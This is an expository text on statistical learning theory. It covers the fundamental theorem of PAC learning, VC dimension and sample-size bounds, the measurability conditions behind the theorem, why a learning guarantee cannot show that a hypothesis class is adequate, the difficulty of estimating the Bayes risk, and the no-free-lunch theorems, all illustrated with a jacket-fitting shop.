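(*Understanding Machine Learning* and lecture notes by Wu (2019), *Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, contain a slip at the Hoeffding step. They use an exponent that is right for numbers between 0 and 1, but the differences here run from −1 to 1, so the exponent should be a quarter as large. Only the constants change.)

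### The fundamental theorem

For two labels, with the share of mistakes as the measure of error, the following conditions on a class H are equivalent:

- H has the uniform convergence property.
- ERM is a successful PAC learner for H.
- H is PAC learnable by some learner.
- H has finite VC dimension.

The proof is a cycle of implications. Finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence by the Sauer–Shelah lemma and the ghost sample argument, with a sample size that depends on d, ε and δ but not on the distribution. Uniform convergence implies that ERM succeeds, because on a representative sample the rule with the lowest training error has nearly the lowest true risk. ERM is itself a learner, so if it succeeds, the class is learnable.

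It remains to show that a learnable class has finite VC dimension. Suppose the dimension is infinite. Then for any sample size m, the class shatters some set of 2m inputs. The class contains every labelling of that set, so m examples from it give no information about the labels of the other inputs. By the no-free-lunch theorem, every learner therefore does badly on some distribution for which the class contains a perfect hypothesis.

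This last step uses only realizable distributions, so if some algorithm can learn a class on those, ERM can learn it on every distribution. For two labels, this means that ERM can learn every class that any algorithm can learn, if we ignore computing time.

Theorists have since added further equivalent conditions. Formal Learning Theory Kernel's *What This Chapter Established*, part of an online plan for a computer-checked version of the theory, lists the existence of a finite compression scheme as one of them. A class has such a scheme if, for any sample that some hypothesis in the class labels perfectly, one can keep at most a fixed number of examples and reconstruct the labels of the rest. For upright rectangles, four customers are enough, because they fix the edges of the smallest rectangle around everyone the jacket fitted. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth asked in 1986 whether every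 class of finite VC dimension has a finite compression scheme, and Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that it does.

### The quantitative version

There are constants C₁ and C₂, the same for every class, such that the sample size needed for agnostic learning satisfies

$$C_1\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\;\le\;m_H(\varepsilon,\delta)\;\le\;C_2\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

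The same bounds, with suitable constants, hold for uniform convergence. Proving the upper bound requires a more careful argument than the ghost-sample one above, which leaves an extra logarithmic factor. In the realizable case, ε replaces ε² in the denominator, but the standard upper bound for ERM multiplies d by ln(1/ε).

The theorem does not give values for C₁ and C₂. For upright rectangles, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is about 700, so the shop needs between 700C₁ and 700C₂ customers. As with finite classes, the requirement grows quickly as ε shrinks and only slowly as δ does. But without the constants, the shop cannot work out whether 2,000 customers are enough. It also cannot be sure that rectangles need fewer customers than quadratic curves. The fraction for quadratic curves is about 900, but the two ranges overlap if C₂ is much larger than C₁.

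Proofs that do state their constants often give very large sample sizes. The ghost-sample bound requires about 167,000 customers to come within ten percentage points of the best rectangle with 95% confidence. Counting the rectangles in whole centimetres and kilograms required 3,785, and even the crude count of 64-bit rectangles required only 36,227. When the shop can count its rules, counting may well give a smaller sample size. The VC dimension is most useful when there is no sensible way to count the rules, and for showing which classes are learnable at all.

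### Learners that need fewer examples than ERM

The extra ln(1/ε) in the realizable case is a real weakness of ERM. Steve Hanneke found the first learner without it in 2016, which trains many ERM rules on carefully chosen parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, studied a much simpler vote. The learner splits the sample into three equal parts, finds a rule with no training errors on each, and predicts whatever at least two of the three rules predict. They showed that this learner's average error is of the optimal order, which no single ERM rule can guarantee. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that the learner is also optimal in the PAC sense.

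A majority vote of three rules works because it is wrong only where at least two of the rules are wrong, and rules trained on separate sets of customers seldom make the same mistakes. The resulting rule may lie outside the hypothesis class, since the majority vote of three rectangles may not be a rectangle.

"Optimal" here again means up to a constant, which is 10^7 in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's proof. For upright rectangles with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their guarantee requires about 700 million customers. The older bound of Blumer and colleagues, as Rawal and Zhivotovskiy quote it, requires 1,706 customers for any rule without training errors. The vote may still do better in practice, but the theorem gives the shop no reason to expect that at realistic sample sizes.

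In the agnostic case, Michel Talagrand's work of 1994 shows that ERM is already optimal in this sense if the approximation error is not close to zero. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, filled in the range between the two cases. Writing L* for the approximation error, they built a learner whose hypothesis has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a true risk of at most

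$$L^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{L^*\,(d+\ln(1/\delta))}{m}}+\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

The sample size grows like 1/ε when L* is zero, because only the second fraction remains, and like 1/ε² when L* is large, because the square root dominates. No learner can improve on this sample size by more than a constant factor. The proof gives C = 7 × 10^8, so if the best rectangle has a true risk of 15%, guaranteeing an estimation error of 0.1 would take about 5 × 10^19 customers.

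The sample size can grow like 1/ε² even without noise in the labels. If the shop measured enough to settle every case, the labels would no longer be random, but the correct rule might still not be a rectangle. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. The sample size depends on the class's diameter, the largest number of inputs on which two of its hypotheses disagree. Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner had already shown that the sample size grows at least like 1/ε² if the diameter is infinite, as it is for rectangles with exact measurements. If the diameter is a finite number K, the 2026 paper proves that the sample size grows like K^(1/3)/ε, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on d. So in this setting, a class that lacks the correct rule can need many more examples than one that contains it.

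### Measurability and machine-checked proofs

The theorem also requires a measurability condition that textbooks often leave unstated. The ghost-sample argument uses the probability that at least one hypothesis does badly. For an infinite class, this event can be a union of uncountably many simpler events, and such a union may not have a defined probability.

The condition can matter. Under the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute, the numbers from 0 to 1 can be put in an order where each has only countably many predecessors. For each number, let the class contain a rule that labels its predecessors yes and all other numbers no. The class also contains the rule that labels everything yes. These rules are nested, like thresholds, so the VC dimension is 1. Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly and the right label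 is always yes. For any sample, some predecessor rule labels every input in it yes, and ERM may choose this rule because its training error is zero. But the rule labels only countably many numbers yes, and these have total probability zero, so its true risk is 100%.

Classes that violate the theorem's measurability assumptions do not arise in ordinary applications. Rectangles satisfy them because the countably many rectangles with rational edges already produce every labelling of a finite sample that rectangles can produce. *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning* (Krapp and Wirth, 2024) identifies the assumptions the agnostic proof needs and shows that its version of the theorem covers neural networks with the usual building blocks. For the realizable case, *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) shows that a weaker condition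 is enough, namely that the bad event differs from a measurable event only by a set of probability zero.

Gupta checked the main results in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Such proofs tend to expose hidden assumptions. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity (2025)* reports that when Joseph Tassarotti and colleagues verified in 2021 that thresholds are PAC learnable, they had to prove that the learner's choice of threshold was measurable, which textbooks usually assume. *AI4SLT (2026)* extends the work in Lean 4 to empirical processes, the branch of probability behind uniform convergence.

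### Learning without uniform convergence

With more than two labels, a class can be learnable even though uniform convergence fails. *Understanding Machine Learning* cites 2011 work by Amit Daniely and colleagues on this point, and the following example adapts one of theirs. Suppose a loyalty scheme has a secret list of members. Each member's card shows the complete list, and everyone else's card is blank. The learner has to predict what a new customer's card will show. There is one hypothesis for every possible list, and each possible list is also a label.

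A sensible learner predicts "blank" for everybody until it sees a member's card, which reveals the right hypothesis. If members make up more than 10% of customers, the chance that 30 customers include none is at most 0.9^30, or about 4.2%. If they make up 10% or less, predicting "blank" for everybody is wrong at most 10% of the time. So 30 customers are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, however many lists there are.

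If nobody has joined the scheme, all 30 cards are blank. The hypothesis that the list contains everyone except these 30 people then also has zero training error, but it is wrong about nearly every new customer. ERM could choose this hypothesis, and if the number of possible customers is unlimited, it can fail this way at any sample size. With only two labels, a single card could not reveal the whole hypothesis.

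The equivalence also holds for any fixed, finite number of labels, with the Natarajan dimension in place of the VC dimension. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that has two labellings, different at every input, such that the class can produce every labelling that takes each input's label from one of the two. If the number of labels is unlimited, the DS dimension determines which classes are learnable. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning (2026)* gives upper and lower bounds on the error in terms of both dimensions, with most of the proofs checked in Lean 4.

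ERM can also fail with two labels if hypotheses may leave some inputs undecided. For example, the shop might consider only rules that make no prediction for customers within two centimetres of a boundary. Such rules are called partial hypotheses, and a missing prediction counts as a mistake. A class of partial hypotheses with finite VC dimension is still learnable, but earlier work had shown that ERM need not learn it. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, found a different learner that needs a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², the same order as for ordinary classes.

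The theorem also depends on random sampling, and even thresholds stop being learnable without it. Formal Learning Theory Kernel's *The Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning* shows this using the Littlestone dimension, the counterpart of the VC dimension for examples that arrive one at a time, in an order an opponent may choose. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. The opponent can always send in a customer whose height is between the tallest person the jacket has fitted and the shortest it has not, wait for the prediction, and announce the opposite result. Some threshold always agrees with all the announced results, yet the learner gets every customer wrong.

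## Why a guarantee does not show that the class is adequate

Suppose the shop is choosing between two classes with the same VC dimension and has enough customers to learn either. For both, the fundamental theorem guarantees that ERM will probably find a rule close to the best one in the class. A class is adequate for a distribution if its approximation error is close to the Bayes risk, so that no rule outside the class does much better. The theorem holds whether or not a class is adequate, so the shop can't use it to determine which class's best rule is better.

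### The argument

The case against using the guarantee to choose a class has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The guarantee compares the learner's rule with the best rule in H.
2. How close it brings the learner to that rule depends only on the capacity of H, the sample size m and the probability of failure δ.
3. Classes with the same capacity can differ in approximation error by any amount.
4. So the guarantee cannot rank classes of the same capacity by how good their best rules are.

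The definition of agnostic learnability includes the comparison with the best rule in H. Sterkenburg describes ERM as a function of two inputs, a sample and a class, and calls its justification "model-relative" because the guarantee covers what ERM does with whatever class a person supplies. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos had objected in 1999 that such results do not help anyone choose the class.

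The size of the guarantee does not depend on D, so the shop can calculate it before the first customer arrives, but the approximation error does depend on D. Sharper bounds, such as the one by Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, include the approximation error L* and are tighter when it is small. But the shop would need to know L* for each class before it could use these bounds to choose between them.

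The guarantee ranks classes of different capacity only by how much data they need. As Sterkenburg points out, a shop that always preferred the class needing less data would end up with a class containing a single rule. ERM then has only one rule to return, so the estimation error is zero without any data, even if that rule is "always yes".

### Classes with the same capacity

Let x be a customer's rank in height, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the tallest, so that x is equally likely to fall anywhere in between. The label is 1 if the customer needs long sleeves. Suppose exactly the taller half of customers need them, so the true rule is "1 if x ≥ 0.5". The shop considers two classes, right-facing thresholds of the form "1 if x ≥ t" and left-facing thresholds of the form "1 if x ≤ t". Both classes have VC dimension 1, so the theorem gives them the same guarantee.

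The right-facing class contains the true rule, so its approximation error is 0. A left-facing threshold with t below 0.5 gives long sleeves to everyone up to t, who don't need them, and denies them to the whole taller half, so it is wrong about a share 0.5 + t of customers. If t is 0.5 or more, the rule is wrong about the whole shorter half and everyone above t, a share of 0.5 + (1 − t). Both shares are at least 0.5, and giving long sleeves to everybody or to nobody achieves exactly 0.5, so the approximation error of the left-facing class is 0.5. If the shop picks this class, the rule ERM returns will be wrong about at least half of the customers and still count as a success by the theorem's standard.

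An example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* has more than two labels. Inputs and labels are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic is modulo 19, which means that counting starts again at 0 after 18. A learner sees that the label of 4 is 4, the label of 8 is 8 and the label of 11 is 11. What is the label of 0? The obvious guess is the function f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But the function

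$$f_2(x)=(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)+x \pmod{19}$$

also fits all three examples, since the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. It gives 9.

Each function belongs to a small class. Let H₁ contain the functions a₁x + a₀, and let H₂ contain the functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Multiplying out f₂ modulo 19 gives x³ − 4x² plus a multiple of x and a constant, so f₂ belongs to H₂. The coefficients a₁ and a₀ can each take 19 values, so each class has 361 members. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for finite classes requires 1,916 examples for either class, far more than the 19 possible inputs.

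Suppose the truth is f₂. The difference between f₂ and any function in H₁ is a cubic polynomial, and because 19 is prime, a cubic has at most three zeros modulo 19. Every function in H₁ is therefore wrong on at least 16 of the 19 inputs, while H₂ contains a function that is right on all of them. If the truth is f₁, the same reasoning applies with the classes swapped. With all inputs equally likely, one class has an approximation error of 0 and the other 84%, and the truth determines which.

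A class of any VC dimension can have an approximation error of any size. Suppose a class contains a rule for every possible labelling of d inputs that never occur in practice, and all its rules agree on every other input. The class has VC dimension d whatever those shared answers are. Its approximation error is the share of customers for whom the shared answers are wrong, which could be 0 or 73%.

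Reversing every rule's answers on some set A of inputs, which leaves the number of rules unchanged, also preserves the VC dimension. If the old class can label four customers in all 16 ways, so can the new one, because reversing the answers for those of the four who are in A only puts the 16 labellings in a different order. The two classes therefore shatter the same sets and have the same VC dimension. (Reversing right-facing thresholds everywhere turns them into left-facing ones, apart from the label at t itself.)

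Rademacher complexity is a finer measure of capacity than VC dimension because it takes D into account, but it does not distinguish between the classes either. To calculate it, one draws a sample, replaces the labels with coin tosses, finds how closely the best-fitting rule in the class matches the tosses, and averages over many samples and tosses. Reversing every rule's answers on A has the same effect as reversing the tosses on A, which leaves their distribution unchanged, so the complexity does not change. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives a similar proof for rules with numerical outputs, where one adds the same fixed function to every rule.

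That result shows that a standard bound for linear rules depends on how widely the weights in the class spread, not on how small they are. The bound contains the length of the longest weight vector in the class, so it appears to favour rules with small weights, but this preference comes from the way the proof was written. The same bound holds for a class whose weights all lie within a given distance of some other point, however far from zero. The same paper reaches the same conclusion about bounds based on stability, meaning how little a learner's output changes when one example is removed.

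### What the training error reveals

The shop can, however, look at the training error. If no rectangle fits the records well, the class is probably inadequate.

The theory supports this check. On an ε-representative sample, as in the proof for finite classes, the training error of ERM's rule h_S is at most ε above the true risk of the best rule in H. It cannot be more than ε below it either, since the true risk of h_S is at least that of the best rule and its training error is within ε of its true risk. Together these give

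$$\Big|\,L_S(h_S)-\min_{h\in H}L_D(h)\,\Big|\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

So the lowest training error is within ε of the approximation error. If the 3,785 customers used to train the rectangle with a 17% training error are a representative sample, both the approximation error of the class and the true risk of that rectangle lie between 12% and 22%. The same check can be applied to the left-facing thresholds. If the shop records height ranks to three decimal places, there are about a thousand thresholds, and 2,120 customers are enough for a 0.05-representative sample with 95% confidence. Every left-facing threshold has a training error of at least 45% on such a sample, so the check would show that this class is inadequate.

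The argument in premises therefore applies only to the guarantee by itself, before the shop has data. Once the shop has data, it can estimate how good its class is in absolute terms, but only because the class has limited capacity. The class of all rules includes the memorizing rule, so the lowest training error in that class is zero whatever the customers are like.

Checking whether a class is adequate often takes almost as many examples as learning a rule from it, so a shop with too few customers to learn a rule may also have too few to check the class. Computer scientists study a simplified version of this problem, called property testing, in which the labels contain no noise. The tester must accept if the true rule belongs to H and reject if every rule in H is wrong on at least a share ε of inputs. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms,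 2020) proves that for many common classes, a tester that does not know the distribution of inputs needs almost as many examples as a learner. For half-spaces, which generalize half-planes to n measurements, learning to a fixed accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to n, while testing takes at least a number proportional to n/log n.

The proof uses the fact that random labels can match a rule in H. Suppose H contains every rule that assigns yes to at most 50 separate intervals of height. These rules can produce any labelling of 100 heights, so if customers come in only 100 heights and each height has a random label, the true rule is in H. If they come in 1,000 heights with random labels, the true rule has about 250 separate stretches of yes, and nothing in H comes close to it. The labels look random in both cases, so the tester has to work out how many heights there are. That is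 easy if all heights are equally common, but if some are much rarer than others, it can take a sample nearly as large as the number of heights.

Blais and colleagues also found classes that a tester can check with far fewer examples than learning takes, such as rules that depend on only a few of many yes-or-no measurements. *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms* (2024) lists choosing a class for learning as a use for such tests, but reports that very little is known about them. Even for rules that output yes on at most n inputs, where theorists know up to a constant factor how many examples learning takes, nobody has matching upper and lower bounds for testing.

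A failed check also does not show what to try next. The 17% for upright rectangles would be the same whether the shop should tilt them, replace them with ellipses or start measuring chests.

### A bad class or noisy labels

Perhaps the shop should not try anything else, because 17% may be close to the Bayes risk. The training error cannot settle this. Go back to ranks in height, and let the label now be 1 if the jacket fits. Consider two towns:

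| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Who the jacket fits | Ranks from 0.25 to 0.75 | Ranks of 0.25 and above |
| Labels | All correct | A random quarter reversed |
| Best right-facing threshold | x ≥ 0.25 | x ≥ 0.25 |
| Approximation error of these thresholds | 25% | 25% |
| Bayes risk | 0% | 25% |

In Town A, the rule "x ≥ 0.25" is wrong about the tallest quarter of customers. The class is inadequate, since a single interval would make no mistakes. In Town B, the same rule is wrong about a quarter of customers because a careless assistant records a quarter of the outcomes the wrong way round. No rule can predict those records better, so the class is adequate. The number of mistakes the rule makes on a sample has the same probability distribution in both towns, so the shop cannot tell from a training error of about 25% alone which town it is in.

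A shop that looked at the individual mistakes would see the difference. With 2,000 customers, there would be about 500 mistakes in each town. In Town A they would all come from the tallest quarter, and in Town B they would be spread evenly over all heights. Most competent analysts would plot the mistakes against height, and the plot would lead them to try a larger class, intervals. ERM on intervals gives a training error of zero in Town A and still about 25% in Town B. The same question then arises about intervals in Town B, because the remaining 25% could come from noise or from a pattern too fine for intervals to follow.

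### Estimating the Bayes risk

No method can reliably estimate the Bayes risk from records like the shop's for every distribution. The shop therefore can't count on subtracting that risk from the approximation error to see whether the class is adequate.

Suppose the assistant records height to the millimetre and weight to the gram, which gives 40 million combinations between 150 and 200 cm and between 50 and 130 kg. Customers are spread evenly over these combinations. In one possible world, a fresh coin toss decides whether the jacket fits each customer, so the Bayes risk is 50%. In another, each combination has a permanent label that was set by a coin toss. The Bayes risk there is zero, because a complete list of the labels would be a perfect rule.

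The shop could tell these worlds apart only if two customers had exactly the same combination. Among 200 customers, the chance of that is about 1 in 2,000. Otherwise the records look like coin tosses in both worlds, and any method of estimating the Bayes risk will behave the same way in both. If its answer is v, it is off by |v − 0.5| in the first world and by v in the second. These errors add up to at least 0.5, so the method's average error is at least 25 percentage points in one of the worlds, apart from a small correction for the chance of a repeat. The same argument works for any sample size if the measurements are fine enough. In the worst case, no method does better than always answering "25%" without looking at the records, which is never off by more than 25 points because the Bayes risk with two labels is between 0 and 50%.

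In this proof the troublesome distribution depends on the sample size. If the number of combinations stays at 40 million and the sample keeps growing, repeats eventually appear, and some methods give estimates that converge to the Bayes risk for every distribution. But nobody can say in advance how long that takes. In *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved that for any method and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a single distribution on which the method's average error is at least as large as the corresponding term of the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. Estimates of the Bayes risk therefore have no rate of convergence that holds for every distribution, although the estimation error does.

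A shop might plan to use larger and larger classes as its records accumulate, hoping that the approximation error will fall towards the Bayes risk. According to *Statistical Learning Theory*, for any fixed sequence of growing classes, the error can fall arbitrarily slowly unless one assumes something about the distribution.

If people of nearly the same build usually get the same result, the shop can compare neighbours on its chart to get a sensible estimate of the Bayes risk. It is reasonable to assume this about D, because we don't expect a jacket's fit to vary at random from one gram to the next. But the assumption comes from the shop's knowledge of bodies and jackets.

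Richer data can also help estimate the Bayes risk. Suppose the shop knew, for each customer in a sample, the probability c that the jacket fits people of exactly that build. The best prediction for that customer is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller, so the average of these smaller numbers estimates the Bayes risk. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) studies this estimate, which needs no class of rules. It is unbiased, and its error shrinks as 1/√n for n customers, however many measurements describe each one. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 customers are enough to come within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If the probabilities are noisy, the simple average is generally biased, and the paper gives a corrected version.

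The shop would find it hard to get the probabilities. An ordinary record shows only whether the jacket fitted one person, so the shop would need data on many people of the same build, or an expert who could judge how often the jacket fits such people.

### Choosing the class after seeing the data

Since large classes need more data and bad classes show up in the training error, one might run ERM on a large class and then shrink the class to the rules that did well. The shrunken class has low capacity and contains a rule with a low training error, which seems to meet all of the theory's requirements.

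Suppose the shop has run ERM over all 4,131,000 rectangles, and the winner has a training error of 17%. It then declares its class to be this rectangle and nine others close to it. For a class of ten fixed in advance, 3,785 customers would put the training error within 2.8 points of the true risk, instead of five, with 95% confidence. But the rectangle and the records are the same as before, so the shop cannot have learned anything more about the gap between the rectangle's training error and its true risk.

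The mistake is applying Hoeffding's inequality to each rule in the class, because these rules are in the class only because they did well on these particular customers. The luckiest of the 1,000 coin-toss rules, for example, has a training error of about 38% on 200 customers. If the shop drops the other 999 and treats this rule as a class of one, Hoeffding's inequality appears to put its true risk between 28% and 48% with 96% confidence, but its true risk is 50%.

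The bound has to cover every rule that other records could have brought into the class. H₂ looks suspicious because its leading terms, x³ − 4x², come from the three inputs in the sample. The coefficient of x² is minus their sum, and 4 + 8 + 11 = 23, which is 4 modulo 19. Inputs with a different sum modulo 19 would have led to a different class. There are 19 possible sums, each with its own class of 361 functions, which makes 6,859 functions in all. Somebody who picks the matching class after seeing the data is choosing from all 6,859, and the formula then gives a requirement of 2,505 examples instead of 1,916.

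Suppose instead that somebody had written down H₂ before seeing any data, and that the truth is f₁. H₂ can fit three different inputs perfectly only if they add up to 4 modulo 19, which is true of 51 of the 969 possible sets of three, so a perfect fit would have been a notable coincidence. Even then, a fourth different input would have shown that H₂ does not contain f₁, since no function in H₂ agrees with f₁ on more than three inputs.

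The formula for H₂ does not show when it was chosen, and the same 361 functions would have had the full guarantee if somebody had chosen them before seeing the sample. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* asks readers who feel that H₂ is cheating why H₁ does not feel equally tailored to the data. Apart from our preference for f₁, the two classes are formally symmetric. The rule about timing excludes a class built from the sample, but it does not favour H₁ over the many other classes of 361 functions that were available beforehand.

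A shop can legitimately use data to choose its class. It can compare several classes if it fixes the list in advance and uses a larger sample to account for the comparison. It can also pick a class by studying last year's records in any way it likes, then run ERM on this year's. The class then doesn't depend on the new sample, so the guarantee applies in full, including its first premise, that the standard of comparison is the best rule in the class the shop picked.

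## No-free-lunch theorems

Each method so far has needed a hypothesis class chosen in advance. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner can succeed on every problem by working out from the data alone which kind of rule to prefer. The name, which the theorist David Wolpert credits to Haussler, covers several results that rest on different assumptions.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose the shop sorts its customers into five builds, and the jacket fits either everybody of a given build or nobody. There are then 2^5 = 32 possible rules. The shop has seen customers of builds 1, 2 and 3, and the jacket fitted all of them. Four rules agree with these records:

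| Rule | Builds 1 to 3 | Build 4 | Build 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fits | fits | fits |
| B | fits | fits | does not fit |
| C | fits | does not fit | fits |
| D | fits | does not fit | does not fit |

Two of the four rules predict a fit for build 4 and two do not, and the same is true of build 5. However a learner uses the records, its predictions for these two unseen builds will match those of one of the four rules. Both predictions are right if that rule is true, one is right under each of two other rules, and neither is right under the last. Averaged over the four rules, a learner that expects the run of good fits to continue therefore does no better than one that expects it to stop.

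Most textbooks, including *Understanding Machine Learning*, give more elaborate results, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* starts from a simpler one, stated in general form. If there are n inputs and k labels, and the learner has seen m of the inputs, then exactly k^(n−m) functions agree with the data, and at any unseen input exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each label. This is because a function that agrees with the data can take any of the k labels at each of the n − m unseen inputs, and fixing its label at one of them leaves n − m − 1 free choices.

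This theorem shows that the records do not logically favour either answer for build 4, but it contains no probabilities, so it leaves open whether one answer is more likely. A statistician could add probabilities by treating all 32 rules as equally likely at the start. After the three observations, the four remaining rules are still equally likely, so the chance of a fit for build 4 is 50%. Testing a rule on build 4 does not help with build 5 either. If the shop picks one of the four rules at random and that rule is right about a customer of build 4, it is still as likely to be wrong as right about build 5.

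### Averaging over all targets

Wolpert proved a result of this kind for noisy labels in the 1990s, and Cullen Schaffer published a version in 1994 as a "conservation law" for generalization. The target, meaning the true relation between inputs and labels, gives each input x a probability p_x that its label is 1. Wolpert's theorem concerns the off-training-set error, which is the probability of mislabelling a fresh example whose input did not occur in the sample. If each p_x is drawn independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1, every learner has an off-training-set error of exactly 1/2 when averaged over all targets.

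To see why, suppose the sample missed an input x, whose label is 1 with probability p_x. Predicting 1 is wrong with probability 1 − p_x, and predicting 0 is wrong with probability p_x. The sample contains no information about p_x, whose average is 1/2, so both predictions have an average error of 1/2. The argument works for any distribution of inputs and any sample that leaves some inputs unseen. It assumes that error is measured by counting mistakes, and the theorem can fail for other measures.

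Wolpert's theorem seems to contradict the guarantee for ERM. It implies that anti-ERM, a learner that picks the rule in the class with the highest training error, does as well as ERM on average. The guarantee includes error on inputs the learner has already seen, which the theorem excludes, but this difference can be too small to resolve the conflict. If the shop's customers are spread evenly over 40 million combinations of height and weight, a sample of 2,120 covers at most about 0.005% of them, so the two kinds of error are almost the same.

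Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, found a better explanation. Averaged over samples, the true risk of ERM is at most

$$\min_{h\in H}L_D(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|}{2m}}$$

and the true risk of anti-ERM is at least the *highest* true risk in the class minus the same square root. For 1,000 rules and 2,120 customers, the square root is about four percentage points. If both learners average 50%, then on average the best rule in the class must have a true risk of at least 46% and the worst at most 54%. In fact they are much closer than that. Under Wolpert's averaging, a rule's true risk is the mean of 40 million independent numbers that are each 1/2 on average, so almost certainly all 1,000 rules are within a few hundredths of a point of 50%. ERM still finds a rule close to the best in its class, but the class contains nothing worth finding.

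By the same bounds, anti-ERM can beat ERM on a given distribution only if the best and worst rules in the class are within about eight points of each other, and then by at most eight points.

### One bad distribution for every learner

The theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook concerns individual distributions, not an average over targets. For any binary classification learner and any sample size smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some rule has a true risk of zero, yet with probability at least 1/7 the learner returns a rule with a true risk of at least 1/8.

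For m = 200, Sutherland's proof in the lecture notes uses 400 equally common builds, with a coin toss for each to decide whether the jacket fits. The 200 customers in the sample cover at most 200 builds, so the next customer has an unseen build with probability at least 1/2. The sample contains no information about the coin toss for that build, so the learner's prediction is wrong half the time. The learner's true risk, averaged over samples and coin tosses, is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

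The coins can fall in 2^400 ways. The learner's true risk, averaged over samples and over all these outcomes, is at least 1/4, so there is at least one outcome for which its average over samples is at least 1/4. If the labels are fixed to that outcome, the rule that gives each point its label has a true risk of zero.

The last step is to turn the bound on the average into a bound on a probability. Let p be the probability that the learner's true risk exceeds 1/8. The true risk is never more than 1, so its average is at most p + (1 − p)/8. The average is also at least 1/4, so p ≥ 1/7.

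The specific values 1/7 and 1/8 don't matter. If there are 100 times as many builds as customers, at least 99% of builds are unseen, and the same argument gives an average true risk of at least 49.5%.

The coin tosses weight all targets equally, but only to prove that a bad target exists. The theorem itself does not weight the targets, so objecting to the weights does not refute it, but its conclusion is weaker than Wolpert's. It implies that every learner fails on some distribution where another learner would succeed, such as ERM with a class that contains the right rule, but not that all learners are equally good.

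The bad distribution also depends on the learner and the sample size. Sutherland points out that there need not be any single distribution on which the learner fails forever. With 400 equally common builds, 5,000 customers would almost certainly include all of them, and a learner that remembers the labels would then make no mistakes. The original theorem also does not apply if the customers are known to be less widely spread than the even distribution used in its proof. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) proves a version for uneven distributions, measuring the spread by Rényi entropy, which is largest when all possibilities are equally common.

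### Classes that no learner can learn

This theorem proves the half of the fundamental theorem that says no class of infinite VC dimension is PAC learnable. Suppose a learner A could PAC learn such a class H. For ε = 1/8 and δ = 1/10, some sample size m would then be enough for every realizable distribution. Because H has infinite VC dimension, it shatters some set of 2m inputs, so it contains a rule for every labelling of that set. By the theorem, one of these labellings gives a distribution on which A, trained on m examples, has a true risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, more than the 1/10 allowed. This distribution is realizable because H contains a rule for its labelling, so no learner A can PAC learn H.

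Sterkenburg also describes how a no-free-lunch result follows from the fundamental theorem. The class of all rules on an infinite set of inputs has infinite VC dimension, so by the theorem it is not learnable.

For a class of finite VC dimension d, the proof still works as long as the sample has at most d/2 examples. For larger samples, Sutherland adapts it by putting most of the probability on one input and dividing a share of (d − 1)/(4m) among d − 1 others, so that the sample is fairly likely to miss at least half of these. For d of at least 2, every learner then has, on some realizable distribution, a chance of more than 1% of a true risk above

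$$\frac{d-1}{32m}$$

For upright rectangles and 200 customers, this is about 0.05%, so the result barely limits a shop that already knows the right rule is a rectangle. The serious failures occur only when the class is large compared with the sample.

### Why weight all targets equally?

Wolpert's theorem depends on its weights, and critics immediately objected to them. In 1995, Rao, Gordon and Spears showed that Schaffer's version reduces to the trivial fact that if both labels of an unseen example are equally likely, every guess is wrong half the time. They said that the equal weighting defines "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

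Suppose there are 20 builds, and each possible rule labels every build as fitting the jacket or not. Only two of the 1,048,576 rules give every build the same label, so if all rules have equal weight, the odds against this simplest pattern are more than 500,000 to one before anyone tries the jacket on. Even if the jacket then fits the first 19 builds, the probability that it fits the last is still 50%. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz concludes that anyone who adopts these weights is strongly biased, because they are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

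It is also unclear which possibilities should get equal weight. With five builds, one could give equal weight to each possible *number* of builds that the jacket fits, from none to five, and then divide that weight equally among the rules with that number. After three fits out of three, the probability that the jacket fits build 4 is then 80%, not the 50% that comes from weighting all rules equally. Past fits change the prediction only under the second weighting, although both spread weight evenly over some set of possibilities.

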